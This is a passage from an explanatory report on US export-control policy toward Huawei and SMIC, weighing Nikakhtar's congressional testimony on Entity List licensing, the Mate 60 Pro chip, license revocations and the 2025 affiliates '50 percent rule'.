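Wolf also reads the approval rates very differently from Nikakhtar. Like BIS, he attributes high rates to exporters' choice of what to apply for, and he takes a rate below 90% as a sign that the government is being stricter than its written policy. By that standard, BIS's 67% approval rate for listed Chinese companies looks strict, but the 90% threshold is only Wolf's impression, and he offered no data for it.

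Some evidence suggests that foreign suppliers filled the gap. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data showing that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. But in an article on the chip controls, Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School attributes part of the increase to a rush to buy before Dutch and Japanese controls took effect (Fuller 2023). He adds that the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research also sold heavily to China in the third quarter of 2023.

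Nikakhtar said in the interview that approving so many Huawei licenses made it awkward to ask the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own companies. Peter Harrell, a former White House official under President Biden who joined her on ChinaTalk, agreed that writing tough rules and then creating "numerous loopholes" makes it harder to win allies over. He also thought that many chip sales cut off from China would move to other markets instead of disappearing, which weakens the argument about lost revenue.

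Harrell didn't endorse the rest of Nikakhtar's case, and he was more positive than she was about the progress of US policy on China. The history doesn't fully support either of them on allies. Japan and the Netherlands both introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 despite the licenses BIS had granted, though loopholes may have delayed or weakened those controls.

Jason Crow of Colorado, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, defended the controls, saying that the Biden administration had used them more than perhaps any before it and "to great effect", though he conceded that they weren't perfect. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter, reports that he cited the listing of hundreds of Chinese entities, support from Japan and the Netherlands, and a coalition of 38 nations against Russia and Belarus. The coalition has little to do with Huawei, and most of what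 he cited shows how active the administration was rather than what the controls achieved. Huawei's lost revenue would have been better evidence of their effect.

The case of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, comes closest to a test of Nikakhtar's argument. BIS listed YMTC in December 2022 with a presumption of denial for all items. Fuller found that BIS was then much stricter with YMTC than with SMIC or with CXMT, another Chinese memory maker, which BIS had not listed. BIS therefore seems to have treated SMIC, which it had listed with a split standard, about as leniently as an unlisted company, as Nikakhtar's argument predicts.

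YMTC's later experience also fits Wolf's argument. The strict standard forced it to drop its plans for a more advanced memory chip, at least for a while. But CSIS cites press reports that by 2023 the company was confident enough to restart advanced production, thanks to government subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, American machines it already owned and better Chinese ones.

### The Mate 60 Pro

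On August 29, 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a processor that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made at 7 nanometers. BIS's policy for SMIC was supposed to prevent the company from making such a chip. Fuller calls SMIC's ability to make the chip "a direct result of loose licensing".

Licensed machines very probably did help. According to CSIS, more than 90% of the equipment for 14-nanometer chips can sometimes be reused for chips of 10 nanometers and below, so hardly any of it met the "uniquely required" test. Exporters said so in their applications, which BIS frequently approved. Three months before the phone came out, Nikakhtar had warned about the same weakness in the October 2022 controls, writing that most chipmaking equipment can serve several generations "with minor adjustments".

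But SMIC had several other sources of technology, and a stricter licensing standard would not have touched most of them.

| Source of technology | Position under US rules | Would a full presumption of denial for SMIC have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines bought before SMIC's listing in December 2020 | No Entity List license needed | No |
| Machines sold under license after the listing | Legal | Mostly yes |
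| Machines ordered for SMIC's older factories but suited only to its advanced one | BIS should have refused, according to Fuller | Mostly yes |
| Machines that US companies made abroad, in places such as Singapore | Some needed no license before October 2022 | No |
| Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese equipment | Largely unrestricted until 2023 | No |
| US parts bought through shell companies | Illegal for SMIC | No |
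| Pirated US software for designing chips | Illegal | No |

The evidence for the illegal routes is weak. CSIS relied on unnamed industry sources, who contradicted one another. One called the diversion of American parts and materials "rampant", while others said the rumors about complete machines were entirely false. CSIS thought Huawei had most likely used pirated design software, because American suppliers had been unable to renew its licenses since 2020 and Huawei's own tools were not ready in time.

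The timing also counts against Fuller's claim of a "direct result". He mainly criticizes licenses that BIS granted after October 2022, and his evidence that it approved them widely comes from one source close to the equipment makers. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometer chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. It had made 14-nanometer chips commercially since 2019, so it owned nearly all the machines it needed. It had also been working on the process behind the Huawei chip since at least early 2020. CSIS concludes that by 2021 SMIC mainly lacked experience with its equipment, not the equipment itself. CSIS's sources also said that BIS denied nearly all license applications for SMIC's most advanced factories after August 2021.

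So a full presumption of denial in December 2020 would probably not have stopped SMIC from making its first 7-nanometer chips. It could have limited how many SMIC made, because the company needed more machines and a steady supply of spare parts to expand. Nobody outside the government can say by how much, since the released figures don't show which machines BIS licensed or where SMIC installed them. CSIS and Fuller wrote in 2023, so their accounts don't establish how much SMIC's later output depended on American licenses.

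Nikakhtar weakened her own case at the hearing when she said that "China no longer needs us" and could make even leading-edge chips with the technology it had already acquired. If that were true, refusing licenses would achieve little. In 2023, CSIS's industry sources thought her claim was false. They said that Chinese companies together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometer factory needs. Her argument for a presumption of denial is stronger if they were right.

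## What Nikakhtar wanted changed, and what the government did

Nikakhtar presented her proposals to the House subcommittee in May 2023, and had presented several of them to the Senate Intelligence Committee a year earlier. BIS issued a weaker version of one proposal, the automatic coverage of affiliates, as a rule in September 2025, but suspended it after six weeks.

### A presumption of denial for every listed company

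Nikakhtar wanted BIS to apply a presumption of denial to every company on the Entity List. The change would mostly affect Huawei, SMIC and the other exceptions, since most listed companies already face that standard. She wrote in her 2022 Senate testimony that "the majority" of licenses for listed companies were subject to a presumption of denial, which is hard to reconcile with the 81% figure she gave the House a year later.

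Foreign suppliers could take the business American companies lose. Nikakhtar argued in 2022 that allies would follow a firm American lead, as she said they had with Huawei. In her account, they quietly cut their sales after the May 2019 listing, though no law required it, because Washington had given them "top cover". She credited this with the "crushing defeat" of Huawei's smartphone business.

The timing makes this doubtful. Huawei's revenue fell in 2021, after BIS had widened the foreign direct product rule, which legally bound many foreign chipmakers. So Huawei's losses are better evidence for controls that reach foreign suppliers than for relying on allies' goodwill.

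BIS still described Huawei and SMIC as exceptions in July 2024, so the looser standards for 4G items and most chipmaking equipment were apparently still in place then. In a September 2025 press release, BIS (2025) wrote that the policy for listed parties is "generally a presumption of denial". "Generally" allows for the same exceptions, but doesn't show which standard either company faces now.

### Revoking licenses

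A stricter standard affects only new applications, and licenses generally last four years, so exporters could keep shipping to Huawei long after BIS tightened its policy. Revoking the licenses would stop those sales, but American companies would then find it harder to rely on any license when signing a contract.

In her 2022 and 2023 testimony, Nikakhtar asked BIS to refuse licenses, but not to revoke those it had already issued. McCaul and nine other House Republicans asked for revocation on September 14, 2023, two weeks after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. Their letter to Estevez made seven demands, including that BIS "revoke all existing licenses for SMIC and Huawei" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). The signatories included Mast and the chairs of the Armed Services Committee, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the select committee on China.

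They also went further than Nikakhtar in other ways. They wanted a policy of denial, which is stricter than a presumption of denial, for all items under US export jurisdiction that either company might buy. They also asked for sanctions blocking the two companies' assets and criminal charges against their executives.

BIS had revoked Huawei licenses before. In January 2021, in the last days of President Trump's first term, Reuters reported that the administration had told Intel and other suppliers it was revoking some of their licenses and intended to reject dozens of pending applications. The period in which BIS approved 113 Huawei applications began before these revocations and ended after them, so that total may include licenses that exporters soon lost.

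The next known revocations came in 2024. On May 7 the Commerce Department confirmed that it had "revoked certain licenses for exports to Huawei", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Chicago, but it didn't name the exporters. Fortune (2024) reported that the decision affected the American chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm, and that Republicans including McCaul, Elise Stefanik and Marco Rubio had been urging Commerce to act. In July, BIS said it had revoked eight Huawei-related licenses so far that year.

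That was far less than the committee chairs had asked for. It probably cost Qualcomm little, because the company already expected no chip revenue from Huawei after 2024. Qualcomm had said so in a regulatory filing, according to The Korea Times (2024). Huawei was also recovering by then. Its smartphone sales in early 2024 were up 64% from a year earlier, partly because of the Mate 60 Pro.

### Sensitive exports to China

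Nikakhtar also wanted a presumption of denial for sensitive technology sold to any buyer in China, whether listed or not. She called this "very drastic" but saw no other way to prevent misuse. Most trade would continue as before, because few exports to China need a license, but those few include some of the most valuable chips and machines.

Industry groups argue that rules this strict would drive American companies abroad. Nikakhtar replied that no other country offers the same legal protection, stability and infrastructure. Her argument may hold for headquarters, but it is less convincing for factories, since American companies were already making some of SMIC's machines in places such as Singapore.

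She also wanted to close some indirect routes to China. In 2023, a foreign-made product generally did not need a US license to be sent there if controlled American content made up no more than 25% of it, and she wanted a lower limit for sensitive items. She also proposed a "see-through" rule, like the one for arms exports, under which a controlled part stays controlled when a manufacturer builds it into something else. Without such a rule, an exporter could send China a gaming computer without a license even if the chip inside would have needed one on its own.

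Her most severe proposal was that BIS license no sensitive controlled items to China until the Chinese government allowed full end-use checks and BIS was satisfied that diversion had stopped. In 2022 she told senators that American officials had to ask the Chinese government in advance for permission to do the checks and often waited weeks, which gave the government time to tamper with a company's records. She also wanted BIS to train its officers in forensic auditing and to publish reports of these checks, with business secrets removed.

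Nikakhtar believes Chinese law compels companies to divert technology. If so, opening every factory to inspectors would not meet her second condition, and the ban would probably become permanent. The ban would also give China little reason to cooperate if, as she told the House, China no longer needs American technology.

A smaller threat seems to have had some effect. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, BIS could add the company to its Unverified List, which imposes extra conditions on exports. After another 60 days, it could add the company to the Entity List. By December, BIS had completed enough checks to take about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List. This shows that China would allow more checks under pressure, but it doesn't show that the checks were thorough, which was Nikakhtar's main concern the following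 May.

In January 2026 BIS moved away from what she had proposed, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, and comparable chips. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a legal note for exporters, explains that an independent American laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory can confirm what the exporter is sending, but not who later uses the chips, which an end-use check is meant to establish. The note also questions whether the Chinese government will let its companies buy them.

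BIS tightened other chip controls in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies even to customers based outside China if their ultimate parent is headquartered there. Nikakhtar had complained in 2023 that Chinese companies could avoid the October 2022 controls by incorporating abroad, and the parent-company test addresses that problem for these data centers.

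The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears the chips could be diverted. It exempts some sales to American companies there. How much these requirements restrict sales will depend on how BIS reviews the applications, as Nikakhtar argued about the Entity List.

### Votes on license applications

Nikakhtar wanted to take the final say on disputed licenses away from BIS's assistant secretary for export administration. Under her plan, the under secretary who runs BIS would lead the process, because that official also hears from the bureau's enforcement side. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy would each have one equal vote, and the president's National Security Council would break ties.

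If Wolf is right that each department already has one vote, part of this change would be unnecessary. By his figures, few cases would reach the final vote anyway. The indirect effect could be larger, because Defense officials might contest more licenses if they thought they could win, and BIS officials might then approve fewer in the first place.

The council works for the president, who may want to use export controls as a bargaining chip, as senators feared would happen with Huawei's listing in 2019. Giving the council a tie-breaking vote would therefore risk letting trade negotiations influence decisions on individual licenses.

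By 2024, House Republicans were less worried about White House influence. In a report on BIS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) praised both the Trump and Biden administrations for exerting more control over the bureau, mainly from the White House. The committee wanted licensing officials to be "more willing to deny licenses" and argued that Congress had to act to make the changes last.

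The National Security Council has since directly helped write export rules. In its press release on the November 2026 data center rule, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the council. That gave the council power over the policy itself, which affects far more sales than a tie-breaking vote would, but it didn't change how departments vote on applications.

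### Affiliates and Honor

Nikakhtar gave Honor, a phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020, as her example of an affiliate that BIS should have listed. She told the subcommittee that Honor had been helping Huawei get around its listing, and found it "astounding" that BIS still hadn't listed Honor. She cited a 2021 article in the technology magazine *Wired* about Honor's remaining ties to Huawei.

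To catch such companies, Nikakhtar wanted BIS to use tests from trade law to identify the subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies. When the Commerce Department investigates unfairly priced imports, she said, it typically treats a government's 25% stake in a company as control and a 5% stake as affiliation. It also considers ties such as shared directors or managers, family relationships, and close dealings between a supplier and a customer.

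Nikakhtar wanted BIS to list by name as many affiliates as it could identify from ownership. A regulation would cover affiliates with less formal ties without naming them, and exporters would have to investigate their own buyers. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, she told Perry that "if you cannot do your own due diligence, then don't export". Exporters who were unsure about a buyer could ask it for a written certification or drop the sale.

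This would spare BIS a great deal of work when it was short of staff. Wolf told the same hearing that the bureau needed at least double its budget, Export Compliance Daily reported. Exporters, however, would have to find small ownership stakes and personal connections in a country whose regulatory system Nikakhtar herself calls opaque. Many would probably give up legitimate sales to avoid the risk, a loss she considers acceptable.

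BIS adopted a narrower version on September 29, 2025. Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues (2025) explained it to clients of her law firm in *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls with New "50 Percent Rule"*. A foreign company automatically comes under Entity List restrictions if companies on the list together own at least 50% of it. The Treasury Department uses the same threshold for financial sanctions.

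| | Nikakhtar's proposal (2023) | BIS rule (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | 25% for control, 5% for affiliation | 50%, counting all listed owners together |
| Shared directors, family ties and similar links | Can be enough | Not enough without the ownership |
| Location of affiliates | China, Russia and other countries of concern | Any foreign country |
| Who identifies them | BIS where it can, exporters for the rest | Exporters |

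Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, says that if an affiliate has several listed owners, BIS applies the strictest requirements that any of them faces. A company owned only by SMIC would presumably get SMIC's split standard, so by Nikakhtar's reasoning, covering more affiliates achieves little where the parent's standard is loose.

The rule might not have covered Honor either. When Huawei sold the brand, it said it would keep no shares. If that is true, Honor would also pass the 25% and 5% tests, and only Nikakhtar's broader test of business ties could cover it. But BIS didn't need a new test to restrict Honor, since the End-User Review Committee could already vote to list it. The obstacle was more likely a lack of agreement or evidence than a gap in the law.

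Even at 50%, the rule extended Entity List restrictions to more than 20,000 additional companies, according to The Wire China (2025). To ease the change, BIS (2025) allowed some transactions with affiliates to continue until November 28 and let affiliates ask for changes to their restrictions. It also invited comments on whether to lower the threshold, according to a legal note on Mondaq. A lower threshold would have brought the rule closer to Nikakhtar's proposal.

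The rule angered the Chinese government and became central to a sharp decline in relations that October. After the two countries agreed to a trade truce, BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025. Nikakhtar's lower thresholds would have covered many more companies, so China would probably have resisted her version at least as strongly.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. BIS gave no reason in its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and said it would consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again, the 50% rule will take effect again when the suspension ends.
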